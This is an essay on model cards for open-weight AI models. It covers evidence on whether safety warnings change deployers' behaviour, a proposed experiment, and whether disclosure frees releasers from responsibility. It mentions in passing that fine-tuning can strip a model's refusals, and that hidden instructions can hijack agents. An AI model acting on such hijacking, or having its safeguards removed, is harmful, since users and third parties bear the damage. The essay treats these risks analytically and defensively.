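Even a good warning achieves little if the precaution is inconvenient. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017) describes an experiment with a sign warning that a door was broken and could cause injury. The sign had virtually no effect unless there was another door a few feet away. Similarly, signs about eye injuries in racquetball led more players to wear goggles only when the goggles were available beside the courts.

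### Doctors and drug-safety warnings

Deployers usually have technical training and choose a product on behalf of other people, so in some ways they are more like doctors than shoppers. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns of a new risk from an approved medicine, it can alert doctors and the public or require a stronger warning on the label. Dusetzina et al. (2012) reviewed 49 studies of such warnings, covering 16 medicines or classes of medicine. A few warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. An announcement from the university where the review's director worked described the impact as "varied and unpredictable" (UChicago Medicine, *Study*, 2012).

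Doctors' responses to FDA warnings often only partly matched what the agency had asked for. When it advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, monitoring rose modestly and soon fell back, while use of the drug generally declined. Some doctors apparently found it easier to avoid the drug than to do the extra work. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescriptions for other groups too. Repeated warnings tended to have larger but slower effects, and warnings reduced new prescriptions more than existing ones.

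Avoiding a drug can cause harm. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* examines FDA warnings about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. After the warnings, the US health system for veterans added safety measures and its doctors prescribed less varenicline. This drop in prescribing may have harmed public health. The researchers could not separate the effects of the FDA's warnings from those of the health system's own guidance.

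Even these mixed results may overstate how well warnings work. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England Following a Direct Healthcare Professional Communication on Mirabegron*, a study of a British drug warning, points out that many evaluations only compare prescribing before and after a warning, so a decline that had already begun may be mistaken for an effect of the warning. Studies that allowed for existing trends tended to find smaller or mixed effects.

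The closest parallel in AI is the advice to retest a model after each round of fine-tuning. A deployer may retest once and then stop, as doctors did with monitoring. The deployer may also switch to a rival model whose card has no such warning, even if fine-tuning weakens that model's refusals just as easily.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the party that discloses. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was high, and they inflated their advice more when they had to disclose this interest than when it stayed hidden. Participants allowed for the bias somewhat, but not enough.

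Not every later experiment has found this. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported that disclosing an adviser's interests made little difference in either direction.

It is uncertain whether model cards have a similar effect. A product warning differs from a declaration of interest, and a company that releases a model has a reputation to protect, unlike a participant in a short experiment. But the company might put less effort into safety tuning once it has warned deployers that they need their own safeguards. Testing this would require comparing companies' safety work before and after they adopted such warnings.

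### What researchers know about model cards

*What's documented in AI* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. In October 2022, only 42.8% of the site's 74,970 models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The most-downloaded models also tended to have longer cards.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Chae and colleagues that downloads were almost unrelated to the number of safety keywords. But they looked only at the 500 most popular models, nearly all of which had a card. Length is also a poor measure of how much safety information a card contains, because a card can be long just from listing many benchmark scores.

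Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. This is better evidence than a comparison of existing cards, because the researchers made the change themselves. In a comparison of existing cards, popular models may have better cards because their developers have more staff, or good cards may attract users.

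A rise in downloads does not show that a model card has made deployment safer. Suppose a model has 1,000 downloads a week, 100 of them by firms building health chatbots, for which it is unsuitable. If a new card deters 60 of these firms and attracts 200 other users, downloads rise by 14%. If a different card deters nobody and attracts 140 new users, some of whom also build health chatbots, downloads rise by the same amount, but so does the number of unsuitable products. A card that only deterred the 60 firms would make deployment safer but reduce downloads.

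Recent work still focuses on what model cards contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assessed 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Only about 60% listed uses the model was not intended for, which is among the most useful information a card can give a deployer. The 2026 audit by Chae and colleagues also examined the documents and not their readers, so neither study can show whether deployers who read a warning added a filter.

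### How far the evidence applies to deployers

People are probably less likely to notice a warning in a model card than one on a product label. Warnings work best when they are close to the hazard in space and time. In one experiment cited by Wogalter and colleagues, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were using. One engineer may read a model card in March, and a colleague may fine-tune the model in June without looking at it. Someone who downloads a derivative may never see the original card. If the fine-tuning software showed a short message at the start of a training run, the warning would be much closer to the hazard.

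Sending a warning directly to users might also help. Heiden Associates report a study of gas water heaters with a possibly faulty control. The study found that 57% of owners who had heard of the recall only through the media checked their heater, compared with 74% of those who also received a notice by post. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is plausible. A hosting platform that requires people to log in before downloading a model could presumably notify them when the model's card changes. The notice would probably influence new deployers more than those with a finished product, just as drug warnings affected new prescriptions more than existing ones.

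People also notice a warning less each time they see it. If every card warned in the same words that users can remove the safeguards, deployers would probably stop reading the warning. They have more reason to read a figure that differs between models. The evidence on repetition is unclear, though. Purmehdi found a small average effect of more frequent exposure (0.12), with a margin of error that just included zero. Warnings had a larger effect when advertising had already introduced them (0.49), but only six effect sizes support this.

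Deployers should find a warning easier to understand than shoppers do, because most deployers know what fine-tuning is. But technical knowledge isn't enough to work out which safeguard a particular model needs. Meta advises adding "additional guardrails" to Muse Glimmer without specifying which ones, like a product label that recommends protective equipment without mentioning gloves or goggles.

Deployers have some reason to believe a bad test result, since a releaser gains little by exaggerating its own model's faults. But experience with a model may make them doubt its warnings, because people tend to see familiar products as less hazardous and to comply less with their warnings. A firm that has used one version for a year without complaints may assume that the next version is equally safe, or that its own fine-tuning has done no damage.

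The time and effort a precaution takes are probably the greatest obstacle to acting on a warning. Retesting refusals by hand can take days, and a deployer would have to repeat the work after each round of training. Many warnings in model cards also concern harm to someone other than the reader, whereas most product labels protect the person who reads them. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the patient suffers most, but the deployer would have had to do the work of preventing it. Doctors also take precautions for other people, and they have professional duties and a patient in front of them, yet FDA advice increased their monitoring only modestly. A small software firm would probably do less, unless it fears lawsuits or bad publicity.

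Deployers have a stronger motive to heed warnings that attackers could hijack their own agents through hidden instructions, so evidence from product labels should apply better to these warnings.

Some precautions need to be taken only once. A filter keeps running until someone switches it off, whereas a worker has to put on goggles every day. Advice to install a filter may therefore be more effective than most safe-use labels, and much more effective than advice to keep retesting. A releaser could make retesting advice more effective by supplying a test that runs automatically after each training run.

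Purmehdi's distinction between the two types of label also fits AI quite well. A firm can follow the instruction "Run this filter on every answer" and keep its product. But the firm with the Swahili health chatbot would have to give up its plan if it followed "Do not use this model for medical purposes", so it may well ignore the advice. Releasers sometimes have to give such advice, but they can also say what would make the use acceptable, as Thinking Machines does for Inkling.

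Specific advice that is easy to act on should therefore work better than general caution. The racquetball players wore goggles when there were some beside the court. The nearest equivalent for an open-weight model is a filter that comes with the weights and is enabled in the sample code. Meta's free filters for Llama made its advice easier to follow, but deployers still had to find and install them.

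None of this applies to the warning that strangers can remove a model's safeguards, because a deployer cannot take precautions against other people's copies.

### An experiment with real deployers

No experiment has randomly varied the wording of a model card and recorded which safeguards deployers install. Such gaps are also common for other kinds of warnings. Wogalter and colleagues wrote in 2002 that very few real-world warnings had been tested to see whether they worked.

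Researchers could pay 400 small development teams to build a customer-service chatbot within two weeks. Every team would receive the same open-weight model and the same business documents to fine-tune it on. The researchers would first measure how much this fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, so that the warning is accurate. They would tell the teams that the study is about how developers use documentation, and would not mention safeguards until the end.

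Eighty teams would receive a card without a safety section. The other 320 would be divided equally among four versions, with invented figures here.

| | Card only | Card with a ready-made filter and automatic test |
|---|---|---|
| General wording | "The model may produce harmful content. Test it before deployment." | The same warning, with links to both tools |
| Specific wording | "Fine-tuning on business documents raised harmful answers from 3% to 19%. Filter the answers and retest after training." | The same warning, with links to both tools |

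This arrangement separates the effect of better information from the effect of making it easier to act. If specific wording made no difference on its own but the tools did, releasers would do better to spend their time on tools than on longer cards. If people used the tools only when the card gave a figure, releasers would need to provide both.

The main outcomes would be the share of finished chatbots with a working filter and the share of teams that retested the refusals after fine-tuning. The researchers would also send each chatbot the same 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, because counting filters would not reveal whether a team had installed one badly or made its chatbot so cautious that it refuses ordinary customers.

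Recording who opened the card and then giving teams a short questionnaire would help show where a warning failed. The questionnaire has to come at the end because asking about safety earlier would itself act as a warning. Suppose 90% of teams opened the card, 70% remembered the warning and 20% retested the model. The main problem would then be that teams remembered the warning but didn't act on it, as with the hair dryers, and larger type would not help much.

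The experiment is large enough to detect a fairly large effect. If 30% of the teams given general wording and 45% of those given specific wording installed a working filter, comparing 160 teams from each group would detect the difference about four times in five. The experiment could easily miss an improvement of 5 percentage points, and it would be less reliable at showing whether wording and tools work better together. At an assumed $1,500 per team, payments would total $600,000, which is less than the computing budget of the attacker OpenAI simulated for gpt-oss.

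In a second version, researchers could let teams choose between two models after changing only one model's card. This would show whether a candid warning leads deployers to take precautions or to pick the model whose card has no such warning. Researchers could then test both models to find out whether switching made the chatbots safer.

Paid teams may behave differently from firms with customers. They might take more care because they expect someone to inspect their work, or less because nobody can sue them. A hosting platform could check the results by showing different warnings to people who download a real model. It could count how many also downloaded the recommended filter, but not how many switched it on. To find that out, the researchers would have to inspect deployers that agreed to it, and those firms would probably be more careful than the rest.

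## Whether disclosure discharges the releaser's responsibility

A warning may affect who gets the blame for harm even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose a criminal trains away an open-weight model's refusals and uses the model to defraud a pensioner. The releaser argues that responsibility for the fraud has passed to the criminal, because the model card truthfully said users could remove the safeguards and the criminal chose freely. A releaser can make the same argument about a deployer that read a warning, ignored it and launched a harmful chatbot.

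The argument that disclosure discharges the releaser's responsibility assumes that the disclosure was true and specific enough to act on, that the person who later used the model understood it and chose freely, and that this choice makes that person solely responsible for the harm. The first assumption is often false. Llama 4's model card, for example, doesn't mention that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. But a releaser can fix that by writing a better card, so the other two assumptions matter more.

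### What "responsibility" means here

Causal responsibility concerns whether the release contributed to the harm. Backward-looking responsibility concerns whether the releaser deserves blame or owes compensation for it. Forward-looking responsibility consists of duties to prevent or limit harm, which a releaser can have before anything goes wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that employers can be legally responsible for harm their employees cause, and that causing harm is not always enough to make someone liable. Showing that a criminal caused a fraud therefore doesn't settle what the releaser owes.

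Disclosure does not change the fact that the releaser supplied the weights. It may reduce the releaser's blame for a harm if it gave somebody a fair chance to avoid that harm. It also fulfils the duty to inform, but the releaser may have other duties, such as testing the model before release, choosing a safer form of release, or correcting the model card later.

### Whether a free choice breaks the chain

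The legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. This applies only if the second person intends to exploit the situation and is not acting together with the first. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, reports that the House of Lords endorsed this rule in a case about a drug user who had injected himself.

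Honoré also defended limits of this kind by arguing that without them, people would have to share their successes and failures with everyone who made them possible. A student's exam result would belong equally to her parents, her teachers and whoever paid her grant. Ordinary judgement seems to work similarly. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for Hart and Honoré's principle in experimental psychology, although such experiments show how people pick out causes, not how they ought to assign blame.

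The fraudster fits the rule well. But if the rule clears the releaser, it does so with or without disclosure, because the fraudster knew what he was doing without reading the model card.

The rule doesn't fit deployers well. The firm with the Swahili health chatbot isn't trying to exploit anything, and if it doesn't know that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, it hasn't made an informed choice either. A disclosure could make a difference, but only if it was specific and reached the firm.

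The rule also conflicts with some court decisions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* gives the example of a police officer who fires at a suspect and kills the person the suspect is using as a human shield. The shot was deliberate, and the officer's negligence could make the police liable, but the suspect remained responsible for the death.

Under the article's preferred test, from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, the more "expectable" a second person's act was, the less likely it is to break the causal connection between the first person's act and the harm. An act is expectable if it is the sort of thing someone would do, or if the first person had special knowledge of how the second would behave.

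By this test, the removal of a model's safeguards is highly foreseeable. A releaser can predict that someone will misuse its model, even if it can't predict who. If 3 million people download a model and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for a serious crime, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

Feinberg also considers how strongly the first person influenced the second person's choice, which favours the releaser. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies his test to a woman who disfigured a former partner with acid. The partner later chose euthanasia. The jury did not convict her of murder, but the article argues that she remained causally responsible for his death because her attack was the dominant reason for his choice. A releaser gives a fraudster an opportunity but no motive, so the fraudster's own motives mostly explain the fraud. The fraudster should therefore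 bear most of the blame, but the releaser may still bear some.

### Complicity without a shared purpose

*On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's summary of their book, defines complicity as a secondary causal contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. Under this definition, a releaser can bear a smaller share of the blame without being a partner in the wrong.

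A person can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, which applies this account of complicity to fertility medicine, explains that someone is complicit if they contribute willingly and either know about their contribution and the wrong or are culpably ignorant of them.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula for how much blame a complicit person deserves:

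Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

In this formula, responsibility depends on how freely the person acted and how much they knew. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends partly on how essential the act was, how close it was to the harm, and whether it was reversible. A releaser normally shares no purpose with a criminal, so the second half of the formula, which covers shared purpose, is zero. Publishing weights is usually a distant contribution, which reduces the blame, but it is also irreversible, which presumably increases it.

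In an invented example, a wrong has a badness of 10 and the releaser's contribution is 0.1. A releaser with a vague idea of the risk has a responsibility of 0.5, so its blame is also 0.5. It then runs a worst-case test, which raises its responsibility to 0.9. If it publishes the result but releases the model unchanged, its blame rises to 0.9.

A releaser that should have run the test but chose not to is culpably ignorant and can also deserve a responsibility score of 0.9, so the formula does not necessarily punish honesty. If the candid releaser uses the result to make a safer model and halves its contribution, its blame falls to 0.45. Nobody could measure these quantities precisely, but the example shows that, in this formula, disclosure reduces blame only if it leads someone to reduce the releaser's contribution or the harm itself.

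Disclosure also shows that the releaser foresaw the harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that courts generally hold people liable only for foreseeable harm, because a person who could not have expected a result had no reason to avoid it. Google and OpenAI cannot claim that malicious fine-tuning was unforeseeable, since both warned about it when they released their models. Releasers that gave no warning shouldn't be better off, because any competent developer could have foreseen it too.

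A releaser may reply that the criminal would have used another model anyway. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article about services for drug users, describes a view that rejects this excuse. Someone who sells a gun for a murder is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere. Similarly, if two hunters independently shoot and kill a third person at the same moment, each seems responsible, even though the other's shot alone would have killed the victim.

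The comparison with the gun seller is imperfect, because a releaser doesn't know what a particular user is planning. Still, it shows a limit of the argument from marginal risk. The existence of an equally dangerous model may mean that withholding a new one would prevent little harm, but it doesn't mean that a releaser contributed nothing when someone uses their model to cause harm.

### Who can consent to the risk

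A warning can make a risk more acceptable by giving people the chance to refuse it. *Danger Is My Business* (2014), an article on product liability, says that respect for personal autonomy includes letting people take part in risky activities and buy dangerous products. If a deployer knows that fine-tuning may weaken a model's refusals and goes ahead without retesting, it has accepted a risk to its own money and reputation and has little reason to complain to the releaser.

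A deployer cannot accept a model's remaining risks on behalf of its customers. A patient who gets dangerous advice from a health chatbot has probably never heard of the underlying model. A pensioner defrauded by someone using the model has no dealings with the releaser or any deployer, and reading the model card would not help, because a third party cannot opt out of a release.

Requiring consent from every third party affected would rule out most useful technology. Defenders of open release can point out that drivers, for instance, put pedestrians at risk without asking each one's permission. But driving is acceptable partly because governments set speed limits, test drivers and require insurance, and pedestrians can vote for stricter rules. Third parties also benefit from open-weight models, but a model card gives them no comparable influence over the risk.

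### When a warning can replace a safer design

Product liability law deals with a similar question. In the United States, courts may choose to follow the Restatements, which are summaries of legal principles published by the American Law Institute. *Remove Child Before Washing* (Moore and Lewis, 2021) quotes comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under that comment, a manufacturer that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk, and warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

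Moore and Lewis connect this to a basic principle of safety engineering. A manufacturer should first try to remove a hazard, then guard against it, and rely on a warning only if neither is possible. A circular saw needs a dangerous blade to cut wood, so most have a guard covering the part that isn't cutting. A sticker telling people to keep their hands away would be a poor replacement for the guard.

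US courts have not always agreed. Comment j in the previous Restatement let sellers assume that people would read and follow warnings. A federal appeals court applied that approach in a jet ski case, holding that an adequate warning ruled out liability for a defective design under South Carolina law. Ausness, in *When Warnings Alone Won't Do*, reads comment l as making a warning one factor in weighing a product's risks against its usefulness.

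FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a man who saw a clear warning against fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, but did it anyway. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design that its competitors already used.

Comment l is an ethical analogy here and doesn't settle how a court would treat published weights. Its ethical basis is that people miss, forget and ignore warnings, while a safer design also protects people who never see the warning. This reasoning applies most clearly to a model's default behaviour, such as the refusals that Mistral left out of Mistral 7B Instruct.

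A releaser can answer with another part of comment l, which says that adequate warnings will normally be enough if no safer design is reasonably possible. Nobody knows how to make an open-weight model tamper-proof, so a warning may be enough.

A design can be safer without being tamper-proof, just as a guard makes a saw safer even though the saw can still injure someone. A releaser may be able to filter dangerous material out of the training data, enable an external safeguard in the sample code, or publish a less capable version. It could also offer the model only through an API, but that would sacrifice some of the main benefits of open weights, so it won't always be a reasonable alternative.

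If none of these measures reduces the risk enough, the releaser still has to decide whether to publish the weights. A warning may well be enough if a modified model could do little harm. If the model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the lack of any reliable safeguard is a reason to withhold the weights.

### The case for releasers

A releaser cannot be responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose tool. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses an unlicensed, uninsured driver who was driving carefully when a man high on heroin swerved into his path and died. The UK Supreme Court held that the unlicensed driver had not caused the death, because his driving was not at fault. Similarly, if a fraudster uses an open-weight model to correct his spelling, the releaser has probably done nothing wrong. The releaser's responsibility is clearer when reasonable testing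 or a better release decision would have reduced the danger that led to the harm.

Open release also has wide benefits. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, accept that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. They would still call the contribution wrong in itself, which is harsh on a releaser whose model does far more good than harm. But a releaser that justifies publication by the good others will do with its model also has to count the harm others will do with it.

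Deployers often know more about their products and users than the releaser does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but would keep the regulated user of an AI system primarily responsible. It warns that users may not know about risks created earlier in the supply chain. A supplier may keep them confidential or be unaware of them, and some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact.

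By these criteria, the firm with the health chatbot should check its medical advice in Swahili, and the releaser should report how ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals.

A defender can therefore say that the releaser and deployer share responsibility, rather than that it passes from one to the other. This is a much better position than the discharge argument, but it concedes that the releaser keeps some responsibility. It also needs to specify who does what. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility shared among several roles or teams can become so diluted that nobody is answerable for a harm, and finds similar gaps between organisations.

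### How developers place responsibility elsewhere

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people working on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job, almost always outside their own team.

People working on general-purpose tools felt particularly little responsibility for how others used them. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-manufacturing equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He didn't know how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built translation demos from existing components said he did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, and that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus thought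 he sincerely believed this.

Some participants who worked closer to customers also valued their distance from the consequences. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with users, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Others acted on their concerns, including one team that removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. Users could still have trained such a system themselves.

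Model cards often had low status. One participant said a contractor had written his team's first card. Widder and Nafus suggest that cards may appeal to developers because making a declaration seems to settle the matter. They propose letting people add to a card as the model changes hands, so that a deployer could record a bias the original developer had not noticed. For an open-weight model, this would let the releaser learn from deployers as well as warn them.

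For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of a project that makes software for creating deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. The project publicly opposed non-consensual pornography and banned people for discussing sexual content in its chat server. But its leaders said the open-source licence meant they could not control what users did elsewhere, although they had chosen that licence themselves.

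Many participants made the argument from removability, seeing no point in adding technical restrictions that users could remove. One leader feared that restrictions would drive people to a copy of the software without the project's ethical guidelines. Others thought deepfakes were inevitable, since similar programs were already available. Open-weight releasers make much the same argument when they say that a release adds little marginal risk.

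An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), also found that developers placed the main responsibility on users, however responsibly the developers behaved. The pattern seems fairly robust, but none of this work shows that companies write model cards to avoid blame. The interviews predate most of the open-weight releases discussed here, and the deepfake project was an extreme case. Developers may also be right that someone else is better placed to prevent a particular harm. But the interviews suggest that each group can honestly believe this about another, so that nobody works to prevent the harm.

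### A safe that opens in ten minutes

Suppose a locksmith sells a woman a safe labelled "opens in ten minutes". She keeps her own jewellery in it, and a burglar opens it. She knew how weak the safe was and could have bought a better one, so she has little reason to blame the locksmith. The argument that disclosure discharges responsibility works well for this sale.

A pawnbroker then buys the same safe and uses it to store the property of customers who never saw the label. He bears most of the responsibility for their loss, because he knew the safe was weak and used it anyway. But if the locksmith could have made the safe last an hour for the same price, the reasoning in comment l suggests that he should have. The pawnbroker is like a deployer, and his customers are like the deployer's users.

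Releasing a model with removable safeguards is like a locksmith giving away safes with something already inside, when anyone who opens one can make unlimited copies of the contents. Unlike someone who buys a safe, an attacker who modifies the model isn't relying on it to protect anything. A label disclosing that the safe can be opened, along with some safety instructions, may be enough if the safes contain fireworks, but hardly anyone would think it discharged the locksmith's responsibility if they contained a lethal poison. Even if nobody can build a stronger safe, that would not excuse him, because he could have left the poison out.

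Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a murderer who used the poison would be the cause of the deaths. Feinberg's test would make it easier to hold the locksmith partly responsible, because someone was bound to open a safe. Lepora and Goodin could call him complicit even if he didn't want anyone to die. He should stop giving away the safes whatever his share of the blame.

Comparing an open-weight model to a lethal poison is unfair to releasers in one respect, because a poison may have few legitimate uses, whereas biological knowledge that helps an attacker may also help a medical student. Still, a disclosure of how much effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards is little help in judging the releaser's responsibility unless it also states what the model can do without them.

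### What each releaser still had to do

The table applies this to seven releases. The last column lists the most important duties that each disclosure left unfulfilled if responsibility is shared.

| Release | What the releaser disclosed | Who could act on it | Duties that remained with the releaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No moderation mechanisms, in a notice added after release | Deployers who saw the notice | Warn people from the start, and include basic refusals |
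| Llama 4 | Areas tested and limits of support, without safety results | Deployers, by adding filters and doing their own tests | Publish the results, and measure the effect of ordinary fine-tuning |
| gpt-oss | Removability, failure rates, and worst-case scores in biology and hacking | Deployers, policymakers and other developers | Report the cost of removal and the danger thresholds, and repeat the estimate as methods improve |
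| Gemma 4 | "Minimal" policy violations, without a rate | Mainly deployers considering an upgrade from Gemma 3 | Publish failure rates, and test a modified version |
| GLM-5.2 | No results on hacking, safeguards or hijacking | Hardly anyone, until outsiders tested it | Test for these risks before release, and publish the results |
| Inkling | Refusal scores, removability, and a worst-case conclusion without scores | Deployers choosing a model | Publish the worst-case scores, and state removability in the card |
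| Muse Glimmer | Hijacking and privacy failure rates, and chemical and biological test scores | Deployers, by choosing another model or limiting what the agent can do | State removability, and test a modified version |

Third parties do not appear among the people who could act, although policymakers can sometimes act for them.

The remaining duties vary in seriousness. OpenAI mainly had to complete and update its estimate, whereas Z.ai hadn't published even basic hacking results for a much more capable model. Mistral 7B Instruct was far weaker, so the lack of a worst-case estimate matters less than the lack of a warning to its first users.

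These releasers cannot recall their weights, but they can still correct their model cards, alert hosting platforms to newly discovered dangers, and use what they learn when deciding on the next release. They chose to give up control of the weights, so losing that control does not excuse neglecting the duties they can still carry out.
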